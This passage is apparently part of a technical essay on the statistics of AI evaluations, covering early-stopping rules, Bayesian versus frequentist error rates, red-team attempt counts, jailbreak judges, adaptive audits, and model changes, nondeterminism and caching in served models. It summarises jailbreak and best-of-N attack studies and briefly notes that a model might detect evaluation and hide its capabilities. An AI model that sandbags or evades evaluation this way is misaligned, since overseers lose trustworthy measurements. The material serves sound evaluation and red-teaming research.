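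A fallback rule covers intervals that narrow very slowly. It fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths and stops the evaluation when the slope is almost flat and isn't getting steeper. A run that stops this way may end with a wide interval, and more trials would still narrow it slowly, so AISI's description of this as the point where the data has "nothing more to tell us" is a little too strong. The rule is also largely untested with its default settings. Pilditch checked it with a slope limit 100 times looser than the default, and under the defaults it wouldn't have triggered in any of the main validation runs.

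### The nine validation settings

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three types of score at three levels of performance. The three pass-or-fail settings used GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard mathematics problems (about 5% correct) and GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions (50%) and on MMLU (83%). The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on writing tasks, with limits of 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to vary the quality.

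Each setting had 200 prompts (198 in one case), each repeated ten times, for about 2,000 planned trials. The target width was 5 points. The evaluations ran to the end in "shadow mode", with optstop recording where it would have stopped, so the shortened run can be compared directly with the full one.

| Score type | Trials saved | Mean difference from the full-run score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 59% to 84% | 0.6 points |
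| Rubric categories, 0 to 10 | 57% to 92% | 0.1 points |
| Continuous | 93% to 97% | 1.1 points |

Across all nine settings, the savings ranged from 57% to 97% and averaged 81%, with the mean difference of 0.6 points mentioned earlier.

These savings depend heavily on the baseline. Ten repetitions of 200 prompts is a generous design for an interval 5 points wide. In a separate test with 100 prompts and five repetitions, stopping at the same target saved 60%. Pilditch also calculated plain averages after the same numbers of trials, without an adaptive rule. Over 100 random orders, they were on average within 1.7 points of the full-run score for pass-or-fail settings and 0.3 points for continuous ones. So a fixed design of the right size would have done about as well, and optstop's advantage is that it finds that size during the run.

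To check for bias, Pilditch compared the shortened and full runs prompt by prompt. Six settings were individually equivalent within a chosen margin, and the results for three were inconclusive. The pooled difference was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 0.3. This is good evidence against a consistent bias in these settings, but weaker evidence about the size of the error in any one evaluation, because positive and negative errors cancel in a pooled average.

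The two scores also agree partly because the full run includes every trial in the shortened one. If the model did unusually well by chance on the first 800 trials, that raises both scores.

Rubric scores need extra care because optstop's interval for them describes the most common category, while evaluators usually report the mean. When Pilditch replayed each dataset in 15 random orders, the intervals for pass-or-fail and continuous scores contained the full-run result all 90 times. For the three rubric settings, the interval contained the full-run mean in 0, 12 and 1 of the 15 replays, respectively.

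### Extra caution below 1%

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. A 5-point target then requires an interval less than 1 point wide. The slope limit in the fallback rule also becomes five times stricter. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest success rate was about 5%.

Pilditch tested it separately on simulated pass-or-fail data, again with 200 prompts and ten repetitions. In the hardest case, 0.65% of the trials were successes:

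| Width multiplier | Trials before stopping | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no safeguard) | 120 | 2.7% |
| 5 (default) | 910 | 0.8% |

Multipliers of 10 and 50 used 1,590 to 1,920 trials and made the estimate only slightly more accurate.

However, in this test the safeguard switched on when the estimated rate was below 10%, instead of the default 1%. Without the safeguard, the run stopped with an estimate of 2.7%. That is above the default threshold, so the run might have stopped just as early with the default setting. An evaluator who expects rare successes should probably raise the threshold.

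The model also keeps every success rate θᵢ between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability, so it can't show that an attack works less than once in a thousand tries.

### Whether the reason for stopping matters

Pilditch justifies Bayesian stopping with the Stopping Rule Principle, which holds that a posterior doesn't depend on why sampling ended. Critics object that stopping when a credible interval excludes zero still produces frequent false positives. Both claims are true, because a posterior describes how probable each effect size is given the data, not how often the stopping rule would report an effect when there is none.

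The first claim follows from how a posterior is calculated. Suppose a model with success rate p passes three of 12 trials. If the evaluator planned 12 trials, the probability of this result is 220p³(1 − p)⁹. If the plan was to stop at the third pass, it is 55p³(1 − p)⁹, because the last trial has to be a pass. The factors 220 and 55 don't depend on p, so they cancel out of the posterior, which is the same under both plans. The p-value does depend on the plan. For the null hypothesis that the model passes at least half the time, it is 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second.

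*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) makes the same point about Bayes factors, concluding that researchers who report one can't mislead readers by hiding the stopping rule. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative hypothesis divided by their probability under the null, with each probability averaged over that hypothesis's prior.

With a flat prior on the difference between models A and B, a 95% credible interval is practically the same as an ordinary 95% confidence interval. An evaluator who looks after each of ten batches and stops when the credible interval excludes zero is therefore following in effect the same rule as in the opening example. Although the two models are equally good, the evaluator will declare a winner about 19% of the time.

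The posterior is still correct given its prior. But the false positive rate applies when the true difference is exactly zero, and a flat prior gives that case zero probability.

The bet on a 30% success rate in the previous section shows how the two probabilities can separate. The gambler's wealth in that example is also a Bayes factor, comparing 30% with 10%. Suppose an evaluator considers the two rates equally likely and reports a dangerous capability when the wealth reaches $20, which corresponds to a posterior probability of at least 95%. There are 1,000 models to test and no limit on trials:

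| Models that really have a 30% rate | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | about 15 | 97% |
| 50 | 50 | about 28 | 64% |

In the first row, the prior matches the models and the reports are as reliable as the evaluator claims. In the second row, the evaluator still claims at least 95% but is right only 64% of the time. The false positive rate is about 3% in both rows because it is calculated only from the models with a 10% rate.

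Some Bayesians consider the share of positive reports that are false a more useful quantity than the type I error rate. *Is control of type I error rate needed in Bayesian clinical trial designs?* (2023) argues for limiting this share directly. If one treatment in ten works, 36% of the positive reports from ordinary tests with an alpha of 5% and 80% power are false. This is a fair criticism of relying on alpha alone. But limiting this share requires a reasonable estimate of how common real effects are, which evaluators of a new kind of capability may not have.

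Early stopping makes a poor prior more harmful. In simulations from *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021), 95% credible intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time with anywhere from one to 1,000 looks at the data, provided the prior matched the distribution of true effects. With a mismatched prior, coverage was below 95% and fell with more looks. Coverage was worst when the prior was concentrated too tightly around zero.

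De Heide and Grünwald (2017) found the same pattern in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They simulated a Bayesian t-test that stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The stated odds were accurate when they drew the true effects from the prior. When they instead used a single plausible effect size, the odds were slightly wrong with a fixed sample size and much too high on average with early stopping.

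De Heide and Grünwald object mainly to default priors, which analysts choose for convenience and don't really believe. One standard prior for a success rate makes a rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% ten times as probable as a rate within one percentage point of 50%. They asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet at those odds, and most said no.

Bayes factors can still control false positives when the null hypothesis specifies a single success rate, because the Bayes factor is then an e-process and has the same guarantee as the bets in the previous section. Stopping when a credible interval excludes zero has no such guarantee. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) compares the two rules. With its example settings and 1,000 observations, the credible interval excludes zero when the estimate is 1.97 standard errors from zero, while the Bayes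 factor reaches 20 only at 3.27 standard errors.

The false positive rate also depends on the threshold. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) summarises simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke, with up to 1,500 flips of a fair coin. Stopping on a Bayes factor led to wrongly rejecting fairness just over 20% of the time, so the threshold must have been below 5. Stopping on precision gave no false rejections. But Kruschke's method also rejects fairness only if the interval lies entirely outside a margin around 50%, so a precision rule followed by an ordinary 5% test wouldn't do as well.

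### False positives with optstop

Pilditch's validation shows that shortened runs give scores close to those of full runs. It doesn't measure how often optstop would lead an evaluator to a false claim, such as that one of two equal models is better or that a model exceeds a threshold when it doesn't. The Stopping Rule Principle doesn't concern false positive rates, so it doesn't establish how often this would happen either. Pilditch acknowledges that the principle doesn't strictly apply to single prompts, where optstop's prior depends on the data.

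One of his simulations suggests that the error rate could be too high even without early stopping. He generated pass-or-fail data for 20, 50 or 100 prompts with ten repetitions each. For true success rates between 10% and 90%, the 94% credible intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time.

The likely reason is that the interval describes the average of θᵢ over the prompts already run, while the simulation compared the interval with the success rate in the population those prompts came from. In this simulation, an interval that ignored the variation between prompts would be about 7.1 points wide on average and contain the population rate about 82% of the time. Pilditch reports an average width of 7.0 points.

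This affects any claim about tasks in general, and it affects the benchmark's own score if optstop ends a grouping before trying every prompt. In one continuous setting, optstop would have stopped after 54 trials, which covered only 54 of the 200 prompts.

An evaluator can still use optstop to decide when to stop, then calculate a separate interval from the prompt averages so that the interval includes the variation between prompts. To find the false positive rate of the whole procedure, someone would have to simulate many pairs of equally good models, use optstop to end each run, and count how often they would declare a winner under a stated decision rule.

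## Red-team attempts that stop at a success or adapt

Stopping once an estimate is precise enough suits evaluators who want to know a rate. Red-teamers often want to know only whether an attack can work at all, so they repeat it until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Each attempt is one trial, and in the simplest case every trial has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the others.

Suppose a developer requires an attack success rate of at most 0.1%, and the red team plans 50 attempts. The null hypothesis is that the model meets the requirement, and the team rejects it if any attempt succeeds. A model whose rate is exactly 0.1% fails this test 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

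If attempt 8 succeeds, the other 42 attempts can't change the decision, so the team can stop without raising the false positive rate. Stopping at a low p-value is different because later data could have pushed the p-value back up. If the true success rate is 10%, the team makes about ten attempts on average instead of 50.

This is also curtailment, but here rejection has become certain rather than impossible. *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* describes a health survey with 15 planned observations, where the classification depends on whether more than seven are successes. If the first eight are all successes, the surveyors can stop without changing the error rates.

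A pass still requires all 50 attempts, and the team has to stop at 50. A team that would respond to 50 failures by trying another 50 times is running a 100-attempt test, which has a false positive rate of 9.5%.

### Estimating a rate from the stopping point

Stopping at the first success is safe for the decision but not for the obvious estimate of the rate. If the first success comes on attempt N, the team might report a rate of 1/N. With a true rate of 10%, one run in ten succeeds immediately and gives an estimate of 100%. Another 9% of runs succeed on the second attempt and give 50%. If p is the true rate, the average estimate is

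p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p),

which is about 26% when p is 10%. For rarer successes the exaggeration is worse. A true rate of 1% gives an average estimate of 4.7%.

The remedy is to choose a number of successes r, at least two, before starting. The team continues until it has r successes and reports

(r − 1)/(N − 1),

where N is now the total number of attempts. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, traces both the stopping rule and this estimate to a 1945 paper by Haldane.

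The estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1) is unbiased because it equals the chance, given N, that the first attempt succeeded. The last attempt is always a success, and the r − 1 earlier successes are equally likely to fall anywhere among the first N − 1 attempts. Averaging this chance over all possible values of N gives the overall chance that the first attempt succeeds, which is p.

Dividing r by N instead still overstates the rate, and *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) warns that the bias may be considerable when r is small. For a true rate of 10%:

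| Successes before stopping | Average attempts | Average of r/N | Average of (r − 1)/(N − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 25.6% | not usable |
| 2 | 20 | 16.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 12.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 11.0% | 10% |

If a team stops at its first success (r = 1), the only unbiased estimate of the success rate is 100% when the first attempt succeeds and 0% otherwise, which is useless. The team can still report an exact confidence interval. If the first success came on attempt 20, the 95% interval runs from 0.13% to 17.6%.

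If the budget runs out before the team reaches r successes, the team can report successes divided by attempts. The combined estimator, which uses this ratio for unfinished runs and (r − 1)/(N − 1) for runs that reach r successes, is unbiased overall by the same argument about the first attempt.

Waiting for several successes also fixes the estimate's relative precision. According to Mendo, with three or more successes the team can state an interval from the estimate divided by one constant to the estimate multiplied by another, with a guaranteed confidence level however rare successes are. But reaching r successes at a success rate of p takes r/p attempts on average, so ten successes at a rate of 0.1% take about 10,000 attempts.

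### Attacking many requests until each one breaks

Red teams usually attack a list of harmful requests and stop working on each one after its first success. Suppose half the requests have a 50% success rate per attempt and the other half 1%, for an average of 25.5%. The easy requests take two attempts on average and the hard ones 100. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives about 2%, because most attempts go to the hard requests.

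For this reason, teams often report the share of requests that break within a stated number of attempts, which differs from the success rate per attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model how this share grows with the number of attempts. They assume that the requests' success rates per attempt follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β (here α isn't the false positive limit). After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests still unbroken is roughly proportional to N^(−α).

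A small α means that many requests are nearly unbreakable. Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which means a single attempt succeeds 9% of the time on average. With these values, 100 attempts per request would break 74% of the requests and 1,000 would break 89%. If every request had the same 9% rate, 100 attempts would break practically all of them.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that makes small random changes to the text of a request did worse than a rival called ADV-LLM on a single attempt, but was ahead by attempt 15. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The introduction to their paper gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.)

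The fitting method allows a different number of attempts for each request, so it should also work when runs end at a success. The stopping rule cancels out of the fit, just as it did out of the posterior in the previous section. The fitted curve applies only to the kind of request, attack, model and judge used to fit it.

### Judges who get many chances to be wrong

A red-team attempt that stops at the first success stops at the first response that a judge calls a success, and the judge can be wrong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate the effect of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time. With 50 responses per request, the judge will flag at least one response to about 39.5% of requests even if the attack never works.

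Early stopping also ends a run as soon as the judge mistakes a failed attempt for a success, so nobody learns whether a later attempt would have worked. Rescoring the saved responses with a better judge can remove the false success but can't supply the attempts that were never made.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, without any attack. With one response per request, none of their three scoring methods found a success. They then collected 100 responses per request. A check for missing refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a Qwen3 model following written criteria counted 50%. From their own informal reading, they estimated about 42%. Testing each request only once therefore missed real weaknesses, but more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase check were probably false.

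A red team can avoid most of this by having a person check each flagged response before the run stops, and resuming the run if the flag was wrong. A flagged response then counts as a success only if the person confirms it.

### Runs with no success

If every attempt fails, the team can put an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is 5%, 58 attempts all fail 5.1% of the time, and 59 all fail 4.8% of the time. So 59 failures in 59 planned attempts support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 5%. In general, the limit after n failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Kaur gives limits of 0.57% for 520 clean prompts and 0.14% for 2,100, provided the prompts are independent.

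*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) treats a run that uses up its sampling budget without an unsafe response as censored, meaning that the first unsafe response would come at some unknown point after the budget runs out. If a model gives an unsafe response once in a million samples, a run of ten samples on a prompt will almost always be censored.

A team that needs 59 straight failures may want to start again after a success, perhaps because the successful attack looked like a fluke. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, allowing one restart raises the chance of wrongly clearing the model from 4.8% to 9.5%. With unlimited restarts, the team is certain to get 59 straight failures eventually.

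A betting test can allow for occasional successes without a restart. The null hypothesis is that the success rate is at least 5%, and the gambler must again reach $20 to reject it. If the gambler bets on a rate of zero, each failure multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95. The wealth passes $20 after 59 failures, the same number the fixed test requires, but a single success reduces it to zero.

If the gambler bets on a rate of 1% instead, each failure multiplies the wealth by 0.99/0.95 and each success divides it by five. A clean run then takes 73 attempts, but the bet survives a success:

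| Successes | Attempts with a fixed plan | Attempts when betting on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

A fixed plan requires the team to choose one row of the table before it starts, while the bet lets it aim for a run with no successes and move down the table if an attack succeeds. For a fairly safe model, this is probably worth the extra attempts, because a model with a true attack success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one success in 59 attempts. Using the bet, the team clears such a model after about 120 attempts on average.

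### Attackers who learn

A skilled red-teamer reads each refusal and changes the next attack, so later attempts are usually better. This makes a failure followed by a success more likely than a success followed by a failure, so the attempts aren't exchangeable.

When an attacker adapts, a plain average of the attempts doesn't estimate any fixed rate. Suppose an attacker's chance of success rises steadily from zero to 20% over 100 attempts. The expected average is 5% after 50 attempts and 10% after 100. Both numbers depend on how fast this attacker learned and when the team stopped. The unbiased estimate for stopping at r successes doesn't help either, because it assumes that the earlier successes were equally likely to fall on any of the earlier attempts.

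The chance of failure can also change within a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe responses was 26.4% on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. If the turns were independent, these rates would produce at least one unsafe response in 87% of conversations, but only 71.6% had one, because unsafe responses tended to occur in the same conversations.

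One solution is to estimate a separate risk for each turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) estimates the chance that a model gives its first wrong answer in a given turn, given no earlier errors, and lets that chance depend on the dialogue. It treats conversations that end without an error as censored.

The other solution is to treat the whole campaign as one trial. Kaur counts 100 probes by an expert, each based on the response to the last, as a single trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over. The team can then estimate the share of campaigns that succeed within a stated budget, and all the earlier formulas apply to campaigns. But showing that fewer than 5% succeed would take 59 campaigns without a success, and few teams can run that many.

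### Two null hypotheses for an adaptive audit

Betting tests can use the individual attempts even when the attacker adapts, as long as the null hypothesis limits the chance that each attempt succeeds, whatever happened before. One such null hypothesis is that no prompt works more than 1% of the time, but a single reliable attack would violate it, and most models probably have at least one.

Zhou and colleagues, in the work on adaptive auditing mentioned earlier (this is a different team from the one that ran the LeetCode experiment), use a weaker version. They start with a defined population of prompts and a minimum acceptable average score q. A failure mode is any subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of the population and has an average score below q. They then test two null hypotheses:

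- The model's null is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's strategy will have found a failure mode by trial m, and will keep choosing failing subgroups from then on.

Rejecting the model's null means the audit has found a failure mode, and rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this particular audit.

To test the model's null, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a prompt from it at random and bets that the model will do worse than q. Suppose q is 85% and the auditor bets as if the subgroup's accuracy were 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, and a right answer by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. If the accuracy really is 60%, the wealth reaches $20 after about 16 trials. The auditor can switch subgroups before any trial, because under the model's null every subgroup large enough to choose has an accuracy of at least 85%.

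An auditor searching for a weak subgroup loses money on subgroups where the model does well. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer a version that splits the starting dollar among many bets, each beginning at a different trial. The early bets may lose almost everything, but the auditor still has the money set aside for later trials when they find a weak subgroup. Another version also uses earlier results to choose which failure rate to bet on.

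The test of the auditor's null works in the opposite direction, starting at trial m and gaining money from right answers. With q at 85% and a bet on 95%, it takes 27 right answers in a row to reach $20.

### Why an audit can't end in a pass before trial m

Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do much better by starting earlier, because a valid test has at most an alpha chance of declaring a pass before trial m, even when a pass is deserved. Suppose an auditor would never find a failure mode, and a test had more than an alpha chance of declaring a pass by some trial before m. A second auditor could choose the same subgroups up to that trial but settle on a failure mode by trial m. The scores up to that trial would have the same distribution for both auditors, so the test would be equally likely to pass the model. But the null hypothesis is true for the second auditor, so the test's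 false positive rate would be above alpha and the test would not be valid.

The auditor can stop before m only to report a failure mode, and can do so at any time. A larger m makes the audit more demanding. Zhou and colleagues suggest choosing m based on the risk involved or the number of prompts a typical user might try.

Running both tests needs no correction for multiple testing. The auditor can only find a failure mode that exists, so the two null hypotheses can't both be true, and at most one rejection can be a false positive. Both null hypotheses are false when a model has a failure mode that the auditor will never find.

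### The two experiments

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from a benchmark called GPQA, with simulated results. Zhou and colleagues set the accuracy threshold at 85%, the minimum subgroup share at 5%, m at 40 and the maximum at 250 trials, and ran each setting 100 times. Biology and physics stayed at or above the threshold, while chemistry varied:

| Setting | Accuracy in chemistry |
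|---|---|
| Large weakness | 25% to 40% |
| Medium weakness | 50% to 75% |
| Small weakness | 60% to 77% |
| No weakness | 92% to 96% |

The adaptive auditor wasn't given the subject of each question. After every result, it retrained a small neural network to predict where the model would fail. Of the four betting methods, the one that learned the failure rate and spread its bets over starting times found the weakness most often. An auditor given the weakness's location could finish in 15 to 25 trials.

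Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the model even though it had a weakness. None of the methods reported a weakness when there was none, but this was a fairly easy check because accuracy in chemistry was well above 85%.

In their second experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. They had human labels for 81 notes in 28 categories, or 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the humans 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. They ran 40 audits of up to 400 comparisons each. The same betting method again did better than all the others except an auditor who knew the weak categories beforehand. The adaptive auditor learned to sample less accurate categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a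 category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

### What an audit leaves out

The minimum share excludes most of what red-teamers look for. A single jailbreak text that always works is a negligible share of any realistic population of prompts, so it isn't a failure mode by this definition. The chemistry questions, by contrast, were 42% of the benchmark. (In a further experiment on bird photographs, the weakest group was 18 of 200 species.)

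The definition is very strict in another respect, because any set of prompts counts as a subgroup, including the set that the model gets wrong. If each prompt has a fixed result, a model that fails on 5% of prompts, the minimum subgroup size, has a subgroup with zero accuracy. With a threshold of 83%, the null hypothesis is true only if the model fails on at most 0.85% of all prompts. The clinical system disagreed with the humans on 12% of comparisons, so its null hypothesis was false from the start, whichever categories were weak. That experiment measured how fast the auditor could show that the null hypothesis was false and didn't test the false positive rate.

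When a red team writes its own attacks, they often don't come from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues say that when auditors generate prompts with a language model, the results describe that generator's mix of prompts. A failure mode might make up a much smaller share of real use than ε.

The scores must also be independent given the prompts. A chat service that remembers previous conversations could break this assumption. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds* gives the example of regenerating a response in ChatGPT, where the new response may depend on the old ones. The random draw within each subgroup also matters. Zhou and colleagues say the auditor in the GPQA experiment usually took the question with the lowest predicted accuracy, which isn't a random draw from a subgroup of the required size.

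Passing the audit shows that the whole model is robust only in the limit as m grows, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failure mode if one exists. Some automated search methods have this property in theory. After 40 trials with an ordinary red team, a pass may just mean that the red team was weak.

### What an unsuccessful attack can prove

Kaur measures the strength of a result by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than another. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response. This result is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, and it is almost no evidence for 0.005% over 0.01%. Even getting no harmful response from 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely at one rate as at double that rate, if the higher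 rate is below about 14 in a million.

One harmful response among the 520 is 1.5 times as likely if the model's rate is 0.1% as if it is 0.05%. For the higher pair of rates, the same result is more likely at the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five harmful responses.

An adaptive attack campaign provides more evidence about a model's safety when its success rates against unsafe and acceptable models differ more. In an example with invented rates, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failure is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide as much evidence when distinguishing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A campaign that succeeds against almost every model provides little evidence when it fails.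 If the example campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failures in a row would provide less evidence than one failure at the original rates.

To estimate the first rate, the red team must run the full procedure against a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability or weakness. Kaur says AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The second rate is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable.

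The same check would show how much evidence a pass from an adaptive auditor provides. In the GPQA experiment, the simulated weakness served as a positive control, and the auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed it. A positive control can still overstate the red team's ability to find weaknesses if the model under test detects that it is being evaluated and hides what it can do, but the control model doesn't.

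## Trials that change over time or affect one another

A red-teamer who learns from each refusal deliberately changes later trials. Trials can also change even when the evaluator changes nothing, because a provider updates the model, a server gets busy, or one agent leaves files behind for the next.

The standard error already allows for random variation in results if the model's success rate stays fixed, for example at 30% of tasks in both the first and last hour. If that rate changes during the run or depends on other trials, the scores are usually no longer exchangeable, and neither stricter thresholds nor more trials will correct the error.

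### When the provider changes the model

Suppose an evaluator runs model A in week one, and it succeeds 20% of the time. Model B is equally good, but the evaluator runs it in week two. In between, the company that serves both models makes a change that adds 5 points to each, so B succeeds 25% of the time. An ordinary 5% test will often declare B better, and more trials make this worse:

| Design | Trials per model | A's expected rate | B's expected rate | Chance of declaring a difference |
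|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in week one, B in week two | 400 | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| A in week one, B in week two | 1,600 | 20% | 25% | 92% |
| Both models in both weeks, in random order | 400 | 22.5% | 22.5% | 5% |

The remedy in the last row is randomised interleaving. Before starting, the evaluator lists all the trials for both models and shuffles the list. About half of each model's trials then come before the change and half after, so the extra 5 points cancel. This works even if the evaluator doesn't know that anything changed. Strict alternation (A, B, A, B) is less safe because going second can be an advantage, for example if A's run has already downloaded software that B also needs.

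If an evaluation may stop early, each model should have had about the same number of trials at every look, so it is better to shuffle within small blocks, such as two trials of each model. If both models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can run each prompt on both at about the same time. A bet on the difference between their scores then stays fair, because a change that helps both models equally leaves the expected difference at zero.

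Interleaving doesn't help if the change affects only B, because the evaluator is then comparing A with a mixture of two versions of B. Interleaving also doesn't help when the evaluator is testing a single model against a fixed threshold, because a model that succeeds 20% of the time one week and 25% the next has no single success rate to test. In these cases the evaluator has to prevent changes or detect them.

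*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression and new system prompts among the ways deployed models can change. To find out how often models change, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's log probabilities varied randomly around stable averages, within a fixed distribution. Changing a model shifts the averages, so the researchers looked for unusually large differences between one day's averages and the next.

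They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a two-week evaluation has about a 3% chance of including a change if it covers one model and about a 28% chance if it covers ten. The rate varied by provider, with nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks and none in 6.9 at OpenAI. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

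An evaluator can run the same check alongside an evaluation for about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The check needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned. It can also detect a single step of fine-tuning, so some alarms will come from changes too small to affect a success rate. Anyone who copies the paper's permutation test should count the real labelling as one of the shuffles, because the published formula leaves it out.

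Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. An unrelated change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. If misrouted requests had succeeded half as often (an invented figure), a model with a 60% success rate would have dropped to about 55% in that hour. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same wrong server, so the error could affect much of an agent's run. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

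The software around a model can change as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026:

- a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, from 4 March to 7 April;
- a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, from 26 March to 10 April;
- an instruction to write less, from 16 to 20 April, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

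None of these affected the API, which programs use to call the model directly. An evaluator who needs the tool itself should keep its version fixed and set every option explicitly.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often gives different answers at temperature zero, even though the model always picks the most probable next token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

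A server batches several users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that the calculation is usually repeatable for a given batch, but other users' requests change which batch a prompt ends up in. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a prompt can produce different tokens in a batch than alone.

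This can noticeably change scores on small benchmarks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured accuracy at temperature zero under different serving setups. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model run in a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation was 5 to 6 points on AIME 2024 (30 problems) and 0.6 to 1.6 points on MATH500 (500 problems). A non-reasoning Qwen model of the same size varied by about 2 points on AIME. Reasoning models write longer answers, which probably gives them more chances to diverge.

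The effect persists at temperatures above zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8.

If each trial ends up in a haphazard mix of batches, batching only adds noise. But a benchmark at temperature zero may then not have one fixed result per prompt, as the bets on a finite benchmark assumed. The distribution of results changes when the evaluator runs A at night on a quiet server and B at midday on a busy one. In most cases this probably has little effect on average accuracy. One exception is a bug in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem that sometimes made the server drop the most probable token, but only at certain batch sizes.

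An evaluator who runs the server can use software whose results don't depend on the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to adopt such software. It is slower, and users of someone else's API usually can't choose it, but they can still interleave the models.

### Caches, shared files and messages

To save work, servers store the calculations for text they have processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This is called caching. Cached and fresh calculations round differently, so results that should be identical can differ.

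*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. The temperature was zero and the server handled one request at a time, so batching couldn't affect the results. With the cache off, repeated runs matched token for token in all ten configurations. With it on, a Qwen model took a different path from its uncached run in 37% of the tasks at 16-bit precision, and in 83% when compressed to four bits.

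Caching changed some answers without making them worse overall. On school mathematics problems, where accuracy was about 90%, it changed whether the answer was correct in 20 of 1,300 cases. The cached answer was correct in 13 of these and the uncached answer in 7, a net gain of 0.46 percentage points for caching, with an interval from −0.15 to 1.15. The paper also cites a user's report that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when a cache interacted badly with another feature, though nobody has studied that case systematically.

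A second cache, which stores whole conversations, matters more for exchangeability. With it on, the model could answer the same task differently depending on which tasks the server had handled before. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each trial, the differences between repeated runs disappeared. An evaluator can do the same or turn caching off, but should check that it worked, because one server's command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place.

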